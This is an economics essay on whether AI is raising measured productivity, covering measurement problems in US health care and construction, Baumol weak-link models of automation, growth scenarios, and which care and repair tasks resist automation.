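### Whether AI shows up in productivity figures

US labour productivity in private businesses outside farming grew by 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and by 2.2 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Fleming (2026) reports in *Q1 2026* that it was 2.9 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and estimates that the underlying trend has reached 2.5 percent, the strongest since the internet boom.

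The breakdown for 2025 gives little sign that AI caused the improvement.

| Private nonfarm businesses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, % | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| From TFP, points | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| From more capital per hour worked, points | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| From a more skilled or experienced workforce, points | 0.3 | 0.4 |

As AI use spread in 2025, TFP growth fell by almost half, to slightly below its average since 1987. AI could also have raised productivity through the second component, because data centres and software count as capital, but that component shrank too. One year's figures can't rule out a gain from AI, since other influences may have offset it. Carollo and colleagues also judge AI's effect to be small so far, and they attribute most of the pickup to causes that predate generative AI.

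Economists disagree about whether AI's gains show up in the statistics. In February 2026, BLS cut its estimate of US job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI's gains were becoming visible, since fewer workers than previously estimated had produced the economy's output. Torsten Slok saw no trace of AI in employment, productivity or inflation.

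The job figures may be misleading. BLS corrects them using unemployment insurance records, which require workers' names and Social Security numbers. Fleming points out that employers leave unauthorised immigrants out of these records, though many are still working. If the correction removes these workers from the count, it understates hours and makes productivity growth look faster than it is.

Industry data offer somewhat more support for the view that AI raises productivity. BEA identified the 11 industries that use AI most heavily, and nine of them had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. They include computer systems design, publishing (which covers packaged software) and film. BEA does not claim that AI caused this, and computing industries had fast productivity growth long before generative AI. Software publishers' productivity grew 12.9 percent in 2025,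 up from 4.0 percent in 2024, but its growth has averaged 9.7 percent a year since 1987.

Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, find that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is the first step by which a gain might reach households, but it is a correlation between industries, and the next step can be unreliable. In the software industry, labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.9 percent in 2025, yet Carollo and colleagues found that prices were rising.

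Real gains may also take time to appear in the statistics. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives, who reported larger gains than their firms' measured results showed. The executives expected the biggest gains in finance and highly skilled services. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers at the San Francisco Fed who compare the present with the mid-1990s, when computers were spreading but the productivity boom was not yet apparent. The comparison is reasonable, but it can't establish whether a boom will follow this time. Fleming cites research that found that fewer than 6 percent of large companies outside the technology sector had built AI deeply into their operations in 2025.

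Even a large gain in hospitals might not show up in the headline figures, because the private business totals leave out government and nonprofit institutions, including public schools and nonprofit hospitals. If AI let a nonprofit hospital treat 10 percent more patients with the same staff, the 2.2 percent in the table would not include the improvement.

### How AI investment is raising prices

AI's effect on prices is easier to see than its effect on productivity, and so far AI has mostly raised prices. Data centre owners are buying memory chips, electrical equipment and construction work faster than suppliers can expand. Carollo and colleagues conclude that price increases for such inputs and for software have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

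The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) cites a projection that capital spending by the five biggest investors in data centres will rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion a year, but it has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because less money is going into housing. The article adds that data centres raise the cost of construction inputs and may draw funds away from housing. A family planning building work could therefore face higher costs because of the AI boom well before it sees any benefit.

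Optimism about AI can also raise prices: if people expect AI to make them richer and spend some of the money in advance, demand grows before output does. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at a Federal Reserve bank think this may already be happening, though they can't say how large the effect is. In early 2026, when they made this argument, consumer prices were 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier.

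These price increases can hide the Baumol effect. When chips and software become more expensive, the price of a nursery place falls relative to theirs, even though families pay no less for it. If suppliers catch up and chip prices fall again, the relative price of child care will rise without any change at the nursery. Higher productivity could eventually slow inflation, but the Minneapolis Fed article found no clear sign of that by August 2026.

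## Whether health care and construction are really as stagnant as they look

Health care and construction have some of the weakest productivity growth of any US industry in the official figures. Their productivity is also among the hardest to measure, so actual growth could be much higher than the figures show. This is probably true of health care, though how much higher depends on how one values a longer life. In construction, researchers have looked hard for unmeasured growth and found little.

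### Why the output is hard to count

Quality adjustment works for televisions because buyers choose and pay for their own sets, so prices show roughly what a sharper screen is worth to them. An insured patient may pay the same $20 for an old drug as for a new one, so the new drug's full price shows little about how much better the patient thinks it is, and a free public service has no price to compare.

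Construction prices are hard to compare over time because builders rarely put up the same building twice. If a new school costs 20 percent more than one that opened five years ago, statisticians must work out how much of the difference pays for better insulation or a steeper site, and how much is inflation. The Aspen Institute (2025) points out that most US construction cost indexes track the prices of inputs such as timber and labour, and few track the prices of finished buildings. Using an input index to adjust for inflation amounts to assuming that productivity never changes.

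Health care output can be measured by the services that providers deliver, the conditions they treat or the health that patients gain. Suppose a clinic has 100 asthma patients, who each make five visits a year at $100 a visit. A better inhaler that costs no more prevents some attacks and cuts visits to four per patient. The clinic's output falls by 20 percent if it is measured by services. It stays the same if it is measured by conditions treated, because the clinic still treats 100 patients, and the price of treating each one falls from $500 to $400. Output rises only if it is measured by health, because patients have fewer attacks.

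Official US productivity figures count services, so a needless scan adds to output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis keeps a separate account that tracks spending on about 260 medical conditions, in which a needless scan raises the price of treatment instead.

Measuring health care by condition treated instead of by service does not by itself make it look more productive. The standard price index tracks a fixed list of services, so it misses the added cost when patients switch to an expensive new drug. The condition account includes that cost. Between 2000 and 2019, the price of treating a condition rose 1.4 percent a year faster than general inflation, compared with 0.45 percent for the standard index.

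### Putting a value on health

The most complete recent estimate of what the official figures miss comes from Ackley, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*. They adjust the price of treatment for the health it produces:

P = (Sₜ − V × ΔH) / S₀

S₀ and Sₜ are what treatment costs at the start and the end of the period. ΔH is the extra health that treatment produces by the end, measured in years of healthy life. A year in poor health counts as part of a year. V is the dollar value of one healthy year. If P is below one, patients get more for their money, even if they pay more.

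One of the paper's examples is the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi, which arrived in 2014. Treatment with the older drug, interferon, cost about $81,000 and gave the average patient 8.28 healthy years, while Sovaldi cost about $105,000 and gave 9.4. If a healthy year is valued at $50,000, a deliberately low figure, the extra 1.12 years are worth $56,000. Subtracting this from Sovaldi's cost leaves an adjusted price of $49,000, which is 39 percent below the cost of interferon even though the bill rose by 30 percent.

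To apply the formula to all of US medicine, Ackley and colleagues combine BEA's condition prices with national figures on spending by age and life expectancy. They end their analysis in 2019 to avoid the pandemic. At 2000 prices, an American could expect to use $512,877 of health care over a lifetime. By 2019, lifetime care per person for a population in the same state of health would have cost $673,483, after adjusting for general inflation. Life expectancy rose from 76.8 to 78.8 years over the same period.

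Ackley and colleagues then decide how much of those two years to credit to medicine. They first cut the gain by 30 percent, to 1.4 healthy years, because people spend some of the added time in poor health. They then raise it by 30 percent, to 1.8, because obesity and drug abuse were making Americans less healthy and medicine had to offset this before life expectancy could rise. At $150,000 per healthy year, the gain is worth about $273,000. With this adjustment, the price of health care falls by 1.3 percent a year relative to general inflation.

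In the official productivity figures, the deflator for health care and social assistance rises 0.24 percent a year faster than general inflation. Replacing it with the adjusted price raises annual TFP growth from 0.16 percent to 1.69 percent. The table shows how this result changes with the two main assumptions.

| Healthy years credited to medicine | TFP growth, % a year, at $100,000 per healthy year | At $150,000 | At $250,000 |
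|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (no offset for worsening health) | 0.19 | 0.93 | 2.80 |
| 1.8 (preferred) | 0.62 | 1.69 | 4.79 |
| 2.0 (the whole rise in life expectancy) | 0.82 | 2.06 | 5.95 |
| 2.2 (larger offset) | 1.09 | 2.58 | 8.03 |

Every figure in the table is above the official 0.16 percent, though one only barely. But the entire increase over the official figure comes from counting the value of longer lives. Using the condition prices without counting health gains, TFP would fall by about 1 percent a year.

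The high figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on the choice of formula. When health gains are large, subtracting their value can push the price towards zero or below, as already happens for Sovaldi at $100,000 a year. Ackley and colleagues describe an alternative formula, P = Sₜ / (S₀ + V × ΔH), which adds the value of the gain to the starting price instead of subtracting it from the final one. It gives TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year in the preferred case, instead of 1.7, and about 2.3 percent at $250,000, instead of 4.8. Growth of 1 to 2 percent a year is therefore easier to defend than anything much higher.

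The weakest assumption is about how much of the improvement in health came from medicine. None of the cases in the table accounts for other reasons Americans may have lived longer, such as smoking less. The offset for worsening health comes from research on people over 65, and Ackley and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to the whole population. With a healthy year valued at $150,000, the official figure is too low only if medicine added at least 0.9 of a healthy year, which seems likely but isn't certain.

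Studies of single illnesses avoid part of this problem, because a patient's survival after a heart attack depends largely on treatment. Ackley, Dunn and Romley estimate in *Quantifying Productivity Growth in Medical Care* that productivity in treating nine acute conditions grew by 7.5 percent a year between 2002 and 2021. This supports the view that the official figures miss real progress. But these conditions are a favourable sample because they are emergencies in which treatment saves lives, so the estimate is weak evidence about dementia care or routine check-ups.

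These estimates are also consistent with the Baumol effect. A better drug can add years to a patient's life without changing how long a nurse takes to wash and dress the patient. In the official figures, productivity in hospitals and nursing homes kept falling between 2000 and 2019. Health care may therefore be rapidly getting better at improving health while an hour of personal care remains as expensive as ever.

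### Better value and higher bills

On the preferred assumptions, Americans paid about $161,000 more over a lifetime for health worth $273,000. That is a good bargain, but someone still has to pay the $161,000, or about $2,000 for every year of life. A family also has to pay its insurance premium at 40, and it can't use the value of an extra year of life at 80 to do so.

The people who pay for care are often younger than those who benefit. About 53 percent of the growth in spending was on people under 65, while about 85 percent of the gain in life expectancy came after that age. Some of this gap reflects early treatment that helps the same person later, such as decades of blood pressure tablets. A household with little money may still reasonably prefer a cheaper plan, but the formula doesn't account for that preference because it gives a healthy year the same dollar value for everyone.

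Ackley and colleagues cite a study of 13 conditions, many with patented treatments, in which prices rose even after adjusting for quality. The study projects that prices will fall substantially for 12 of the 13 once the patents expire, but families who need treatment before then pay the high price.

Health care can also be worth its cost on average and still involve a great deal of waste. For example, a hospital can charge twice what it needs to for a treatment that is still worth more than it costs. The US spends much more on health care than other rich countries and has lower life expectancy, though obesity explains part of the gap.

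### Whether builders really produce less

Construction's official record is worse than health care's. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, by Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), shows that the industry's value added (its output minus the materials and services it buys) was about 40 percent lower per worker in 2020 than in 1970. Between 1996 and 2019, labour productivity in construction also fell in 16 of the 29 countries for which the OECD has figures.

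The decline in US construction productivity depends almost entirely on the deflator. Until 1969, construction prices rose at the same rate as prices in general. From 1970 they rose by 5.5 percent a year, while general prices rose by 3.4 percent. If construction output is deflated by general inflation instead, construction productivity grows nearly as fast as the whole economy's. That correction would be right only if construction had not really become more expensive relative to other things.

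Goolsbee and Syverson looked for another reason building prices might have risen so fast. The prices of materials rose in line with general inflation, construction pay rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than pay elsewhere, and profit margins hardly changed. The two main explanations left are that builders were using more labour and materials for each building, or that buildings were improving in ways the price index missed.

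Higher construction prices could reflect better buildings. One objection is that better buildings would have needed more expensive inputs, which would have shown up in input prices. This is weaker than it looks, because price indexes can miss a switch to better materials. A builder who switches from single to double glazing buys more expensive windows, but an index that tracks the price of a given window doesn't rise. A stronger objection is that purchased materials and services fell from about 60 to 49 percent of the industry's revenue between the early 1950s and the late 2010s. If better materials accounted for the higher prices, one would expect that share to rise.

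Counting houses is a more direct test because it needs no deflator. In the early 1990s, US builders completed 2.63 single-family homes a year for each employee in that part of the industry, compared with 2.35 in the five years to 2020. For flats, the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. In a longer series, NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025) shows that housing units per employee peaked in the 1970s and had fallen to roughly their 1930 level by about 2010, after the housing crash. Car makers' output per employee, by contrast, has grown steadily since the 1940s.

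The average new single-family home grew from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. Measured in floor area, output per employee in single-family building has risen by about 0.5 percent a year since 1990, only a quarter of the rate for the economy as a whole. For flats there is no clear trend.

Floor area doesn't capture better wiring, insulation or kitchens. In *Can Measurement Error Explain Slow Productivity Growth in Construction?*, Garcia and Molloy (2023) tested whether such improvements could explain the decline. The Census Bureau's price index for new single-family homes compares houses with similar floor area, bathrooms, heating and a few other features. If builders improve anything else, the index treats the extra cost as inflation. Statisticians also use this index for other kinds of building, so an error in it would affect nearly half of measured construction output.

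Garcia and Molloy started with the quality ratings that tax assessors give houses. Highly rated new homes sold for about 18 percent more than otherwise similar ones. Even if every new home had been lower quality in 1987 and high quality in 2019, the price index would have overstated price growth by only about 0.5 percentage points a year. Residents' own ratings led to a similar estimate. Energy use, adjusted for the home's size and region, fell by almost 25 percent over three decades, but the saving is worth only about 4 percent of the structure's value.

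They also used a builders' cost guide to price a house with a fixed specification, including the roof and kitchen worktops. Its cost rose about as fast as the official index, which suggests that the index has no bias. Their largest estimate of the bias was 0.8 percentage points a year, which came from a statistical method for judging how much unobserved features could matter.

For construction as a whole, Garcia and Molloy estimate that unmeasured improvements in quality lower measured productivity growth by at most 0.5 percentage points a year. Other faults in the deflators lower it by another 0.2 points. Correcting for both raises growth between 1987 and 2019 from −0.5 percent a year to +0.2 percent, compared with about 2 percent for all private business outside farming. Errors in counting workers probably make growth look better than it was, because builders came to rely more on undocumented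 workers whom the figures miss. In a 2025 revision, *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, they reach the same conclusion and find the largest productivity declines in places with tight limits on building, especially those with slow permits.

Both pairs of researchers therefore regard the weakness as real. Houses per worker and quality-corrected prices are quite different kinds of evidence, and both indicate that growth has been far slower than elsewhere. But they support stagnation or very slow growth rather than the steep fall in the official series.

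Some evidence still suggests that construction productivity has grown. Garcia and Molloy cite a comparison of 200 building tasks, such as installing a given length of pipe, in which output per hour rose by an average of 31 percent between 1976 and 1998. Workers may have become faster at each task but lost the time they saved to permits, delays and more complicated buildings. The physical counts also cover only new homes. The deflator for home improvements, the category closest to repair, is an average of the new-home index, an index of input prices and an index of construction pay. None of these measures what a customer pays to have a bathroom refitted, so the productivity of that work is largely unknown.

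### Measuring a service that has no price

Patients don't pay for most National Health Service care, so its output can't be measured by adjusting revenue for price changes. UK statisticians instead count treatments and weight each type by its average cost, so that a hip replacement counts for more than a blood test. Valuing output at what it costs to produce would be simpler, but measured output would then rise whenever spending did, and measured productivity could never change.

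Cost weights can hide the kind of saving that a health service wants to make. Suppose a hospital does 100 hernia operations with an overnight stay, at £4,000 each, and then moves half of them to day surgery at £2,000. Its cost-weighted output and its spending both fall by 25 percent, so its productivity appears unchanged, although it is doing the same operations for three-quarters of the money. The consultancy Carnall Farrar (2026) describes a method for English hospital trusts that corrects this by giving both versions of the operation the same weight.

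The Office for National Statistics (ONS) also adjusts its annual health figures for quality. The adjustment covers survival rates, estimated health gains, waiting times and patients' reported experience, according to The Productivity Institute, a UK research body. If a hospital treats the same number of patients but more of them survive surgery, its measured output rises. APSE, an association for UK public services, describes improvements in survival after surgery, waiting times and satisfaction with family doctors in its slides on the ONS data.

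This method captures some of what US official figures leave out, but like the American estimates, it has difficulty separating a service's effect on outcomes from other influences. The Productivity Institute gives the example of schools, where pupils' results also depend on their home life and mental health. Similarly, patients' survival depends partly on factors other than their surgeons' work.

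Quality data also take a long time to arrive. ONS did not adjust its quarterly estimates for 2023 and 2024 for changes in quality after 2022. It also left health care out of one quarterly release while it improved its input data, which it changed again in August 2026. NHS England publishes separate productivity figures, and ONS says the two sets differ partly because NHS England uses more recent internal data. People could therefore cite different credible figures for the same year and disagree about how well the service is doing.

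### What this means for detecting gains from AI

A constant measurement error would not hide a change in productivity growth. If official figures understate productivity growth in US health care by 1.5 percentage points every year, a real acceleration of half a point will still appear as half a point. Goolsbee and Syverson similarly argue that mismeasurement can explain the slowdown in construction after 1970 only if it got worse at that time. AI may change the size of the error, in which case the official figures would misstate any acceleration.

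If software helps a doctor find a cancer earlier during the same number of visits, the US figures won't include the benefit. If it lets patients avoid a visit they didn't need, measured output will fall. Counting conditions solves the second problem but creates another. If AI leads doctors to record more diagnoses for each patient, the condition account will contain more cases, each apparently cheaper to treat, even if patients receive the same care.

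Productivity figures for home improvement could miss a gain that reaches customers as lower prices. Suppose AI planning software lets a bathroom fitter do the same jobs in 10 percent fewer hours. If the fitter cuts prices by 10 percent, revenue and hours both fall by 10 percent, the deflator doesn't move, and measured productivity stays the same. If the fitter doesn't change prices, measured productivity rises by 11 percent, even though households get none of the gain.

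The cost of adopting AI can also hide its benefits for a time. When a hospital pays staff to learn new software and reorganise their work around it, their hours count as an input immediately, but the know-how they build up doesn't count as output. Economists call the resulting dip and later rise in measured productivity a J-curve. Writing in the International Productivity Monitor, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) estimate that such effects may lower measured US TFP growth by up to 1.6 points a year, with much smaller effects in Europe and Japan. The upper figure is twice the TFP growth that BLS recorded for 2025, so there could be a substantial gain despite weak official figures. But the possibility of a J-curve isn't evidence of a gain, since it could be used to explain almost any disappointing result.

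The productivity gain from AI may also be small. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Changing the assumed value of a healthy year of life from $100,000 to $150,000 moves the estimate for US health care by more than that. Such a small gain would be easier to detect by comparing clinics or repair firms that adopt a tool with similar ones that don't, and by counting outcomes that don't need adjusting for price changes, such as days spent waiting, deaths after surgery or boilers repaired in a week.

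## Why making some tasks free adds little when others stay slow

The Baumol effect concerns whole sectors, but the same problem arises inside a single service. A medical visit involves booking the appointment, questioning and examining the patient, choosing a treatment and writing up the notes. If AI wrote the notes instantly, the examination would still take as long as it does today. Economists call a task like the examination a weak link, meaning that production requires it and its slowness therefore limits total output.

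In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's argument to AI. They concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They used computing as an example. Machines calculate about 100 billion times faster than they did at the end of the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up.

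### The production function

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model in which many tasks combine to produce one output. Leaving out a term for general productivity, it is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output. Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done, and each α is a weight for how much that task matters. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The model sets it below one, which means that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Within a given task, machines can easily replace people, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

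The formula becomes much simpler when σ is one half:

Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …)

Suppose hands-on work accounts for 85 percent of a service's cost and paperwork for 15 percent, with units chosen so that the amount of each starts at 1. Output is then 1/(0.85 + 0.15) = 1. If paperwork becomes free and unlimited, the 0.15 term falls to zero and output rises to 1/0.85, or about 1.18, a gain of 18 percent.

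For any σ below one, making a task free multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the task's share of total cost and the inputs to all other tasks stay the same. The table shows the resulting rise in output.

| Tasks that become free | Share of cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, in the whole economy | 2% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Paperwork, in the example above | 15% | 7.2% | 18% | 63% |
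| Half of all paid work, in the whole economy | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is one half. The last row is Jones and Tonetti's rough allowance for all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer. They prefer a σ of 0.3, at which even this adds only 19 percent. (The paper prints 18, but its formula gives 19.)

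The formula leaves out the gain from moving the programmers and machines that used to produce software into other work once software is free. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s), and free software would add about 4 percent instead of 2. That is still small, but the difference is substantial for tasks that make up a large share of costs.

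### A $200 medical visit

Suppose a visit costs a clinic $200, of which $30 pays for paperwork. If every visit needs the same amount of each task, σ is zero and free paperwork lowers the cost to $170. Better software can't save more than that $30. Extra paperwork doesn't help the doctor examine anyone, so the whole gain comes from the money or time the clinic no longer spends on it. With the same budget, the clinic could provide about 18 percent more visits if it could find enough doctors.

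Most of the saving comes from the first improvements in speed. Software that doubles the speed of the paperwork saves $15 a visit, and a tenfold improvement saves $27. Any further speedup, however large, can save at most another $3. Evidence that a model has become vastly better at writing notes is therefore a poor guide to how much cheaper a visit can get. How much time such software has actually saved doctors is a separate, empirical question.

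The Baumol effect can also use up the saving. If the other $170 is mostly pay and rises by 2 percent a year relative to general prices, the visit will cost $200 again after a little over eight years. Patients might reasonably feel that nothing had changed, although without the software the visit would cost about $235 by then.

The $30 cap on savings assumes that a visit needs paperwork and the doctor's time in fixed proportions. At a σ of one half, an equally useful visit would cost about $145, because the clinic could use more paperwork in place of some of the doctor's time. It is hard to imagine billing forms replacing the doctor's time, but a well-prepared medical history could spare the doctor several minutes of questions.

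### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti used the model to work out how much of past US productivity growth came from automation, which here means moving a task from people to machines or software. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, while the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Weighted by capital's average share of 35 percent, that gap accounts for essentially all the growth.

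In this model, automating a task adds nothing at first. A firm switches from a clerk to software when the two cost the same, so the switch saves no money that day. The gain comes later, as the software keeps getting cheaper and the clerk doesn't.

Jones and Tonetti imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would have disappeared. This is because, as with paperwork, tasks shrink as a share of cost when machines get better at them, so further improvement adds less and less. In this scenario, capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023. For services, this suggests that better software for tasks already on a computer will matter less than getting machines to do tasks they can't yet do.

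The 87 percent figure is much less reliable than it looks. No statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see whether the results are consistent.

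The results depend heavily on the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported. If the true rate was half that, the smallest gap between machines and people that the method can establish falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the frozen-automation result no longer holds. The choice of σ matters too, though less. The lost growth is 57 percent at a σ of 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, and the higher figure means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The method also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more, using a slightly different definition, and the March version still carries a warning that its numbers may change.

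### Two simulations of the future

The same paper then simulates the future, adding a feedback loop. Part of the economy's output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output again. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by judgement.

In the slow simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration.

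In the fast simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If machines can eventually do all the essential tasks, growth explodes around 2060, meaning that income becomes infinite in the model. If people must always do some of them, growth eventually falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Aghion and colleagues had already concluded that when σ is below one, growth explodes only if machines can do every task.

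In newer runs from Jones's May 2026 slides, the fast simulation reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, while the slow one has barely changed.

The fast simulation starts at 4.2 percent growth a year, about twice the long-run US average of 2 percent, though the economy could still reach that pace later. The slow simulation is closer to the historical record, but it assumes that AI will not change the pace of automation, which is the point in dispute.

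Forecasts are closer to the slow case. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of five groups including economists and staff at AI companies, found that the median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. Those forecasts include population growth, so 2.5 percent implies less growth per person than it would in the simulation.

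In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate much only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can already invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones still considers AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects its large gains to arrive late.

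### Whether the elasticity is really so low

Most of these results weaken if tasks replace one another more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume. If σ is 0.75, making a third of the economy's work free more than triples output. If σ is one or higher, enough of a single free task can make up for any shortage elsewhere, so output has no limit.

Jones and Tonetti rely mainly on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. These estimates are almost always below one, and one review of the research favours 0.3. Replacing labour with capital includes giving machines new tasks, so substitution between the tasks themselves should be harder still. They also argue that if tasks were good substitutes, firms would have spent a growing share of income on computing as it became cheaper. Computers' share of income rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

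This is decent evidence for the economy as a whole over a few decades. It is weaker evidence for a clinic or a nursery, which might combine tasks more or less flexibly than the average firm. Jones has also moved towards a higher value of σ. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from free computer work from 19 to 50 percent.

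The conclusion about software hardly depends on this, because even at 0.75, making software free adds about 6 percent to GDP. It is safer to say that making a task free won't transform a service when the task is a smaller share of the service's cost.

### Reorganising the work around cheap tasks

A clinic can replace some visits with cheaper kinds of care. Suppose AI lets it handle a quarter of its patients' problems by message, at $20 each, with equally good results. If paperwork is also free, the average cost of dealing with a problem falls from $200 to about $133. That $67 saving is more than twice the supposed cap, even though examinations are no faster, because the patients who write in don't need to be examined.

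Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this by treating a new method as an improvement in an old task. Tilling soil, for example, remains the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plough or with a satellite-guided tractor. But their model has a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential, so it fits a service best when customers need the same things done as before. It fits setting a broken wrist, which still has to be done, better than issuing a repeat prescription, which may not require a visit.

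Reorganisation is usually slow. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors had to rearrange whole buildings to get the benefit. According to Jones's slides, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. AI might speed up the redesign, but a clinic must still retrain its staff and persuade insurers to pay for the new arrangement.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a short essay on the January draft, raises two related objections to the model. First, the model assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, but real companies would focus their research on the bottlenecks, where they could make more money. Second, people and machines never share a task in the model, although many workers use AI to help with their tasks. If AI helps a heating engineer find a fault in half the time, it speeds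 up the slow task itself.

The second objection describes a case that seems to me too common to ignore, and that would raise the gains for any service where diagnosis takes up much of the visit. The first is right about incentives, since high spending on a bottleneck attracts research, but that research may not succeed. Builders have had good reason to use less labour for half a century, and construction productivity has still stagnated.

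### Faster automation and robots

Past automation may also be a poor guide to how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. At the historical rate for private business, machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so half would be left after about 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, half would be left after about 16 years. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for most individual industries, so they reflect little or none of the recent progress in AI.

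The same essay suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input. Companies could increase their number by investing in computing, which would relieve the shortage of workers for jobs done on a computer. Physical work such as nursing or plumbing would also require robots. Someone who expects capable general-purpose robots by 2030 should therefore give the fast simulation much more weight than someone who expects them in 2050.

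Other models suggest that automation can keep spreading despite bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data, and when tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data. Machines then improve at those tasks quickly enough for automation to keep advancing, and its spread outweighs the Baumol effect. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation is fast enough. Both papers show that bottlenecks and explosive growth are compatible in theory, but neither establishes how fast robots will learn tasks such as bathing a patient.

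Growth could be rapid even without robots. In a paper from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues model the period up to 2030, assuming that AI affects only cognitive work. They set out three scenarios but don't assign probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| GDP, % above its level without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
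| Pay in cognitive occupations, % difference from no AI | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Pay in all other occupations, % difference from no AI | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |

GDP grows more in the extreme scenario than weak links would suggest, mostly because the other inputs also increase. By 2030 AI performs work that used to make up about 18 percent of the economy's costs. With σ at 0.5 and all other inputs fixed, making that work entirely free would raise GDP by 22 percent. In the scenario, the work becomes only a little over twice as productive, but GDP rises by 32 percent because some displaced workers move to other jobs and the capital stock grows by 56 percent.

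For households, pay matters as much as growth. The "other" occupations include electricians, builders, home carers and child care workers, while doctors, nurses and teachers count as cognitive. An office worker would have to work about 6 percent longer than without AI to pay for an hour of an electrician's time in the substantial scenario, and about 50 percent longer in the extreme one. In the model, displaced office workers move into the "other" occupations, but demand for that work grows faster than they arrive, so pay rises. The model leaves out robots that could do some of the work, which would limit that rise.

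## Which tasks in care and repair are hard to automate

Software can take over much of the paperwork in care and repair, so the future cost of these services depends largely on the tasks that remain. Some are difficult for machines, and others need a person because the law requires one or customers want one. Better AI directly removes only the technical obstacles.

### Three jobs broken into tasks

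O*NET OnLine, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors, lists 27 tasks for registered nurses, 24 for child care workers, and 30 for plumbers, pipefitters, and steamfitters. The table sorts the tasks by what each one mainly involves.

| Kind of task | Nurse | Nursery worker | Plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information work | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Physical work | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| Continuous supervision | 4 | 6 | 0 |
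| Work whose value depends on a person doing it | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The sorting is rough because many tasks fit more than one category. Giving a patient medicine counts as physical work, for example, though the nurse also has to watch for side effects. Information work includes a nurse interpreting test results, a nursery worker writing lesson plans and a plumber estimating costs. The last row includes supporting a child's emotional development and teaching a patient's family about an illness.

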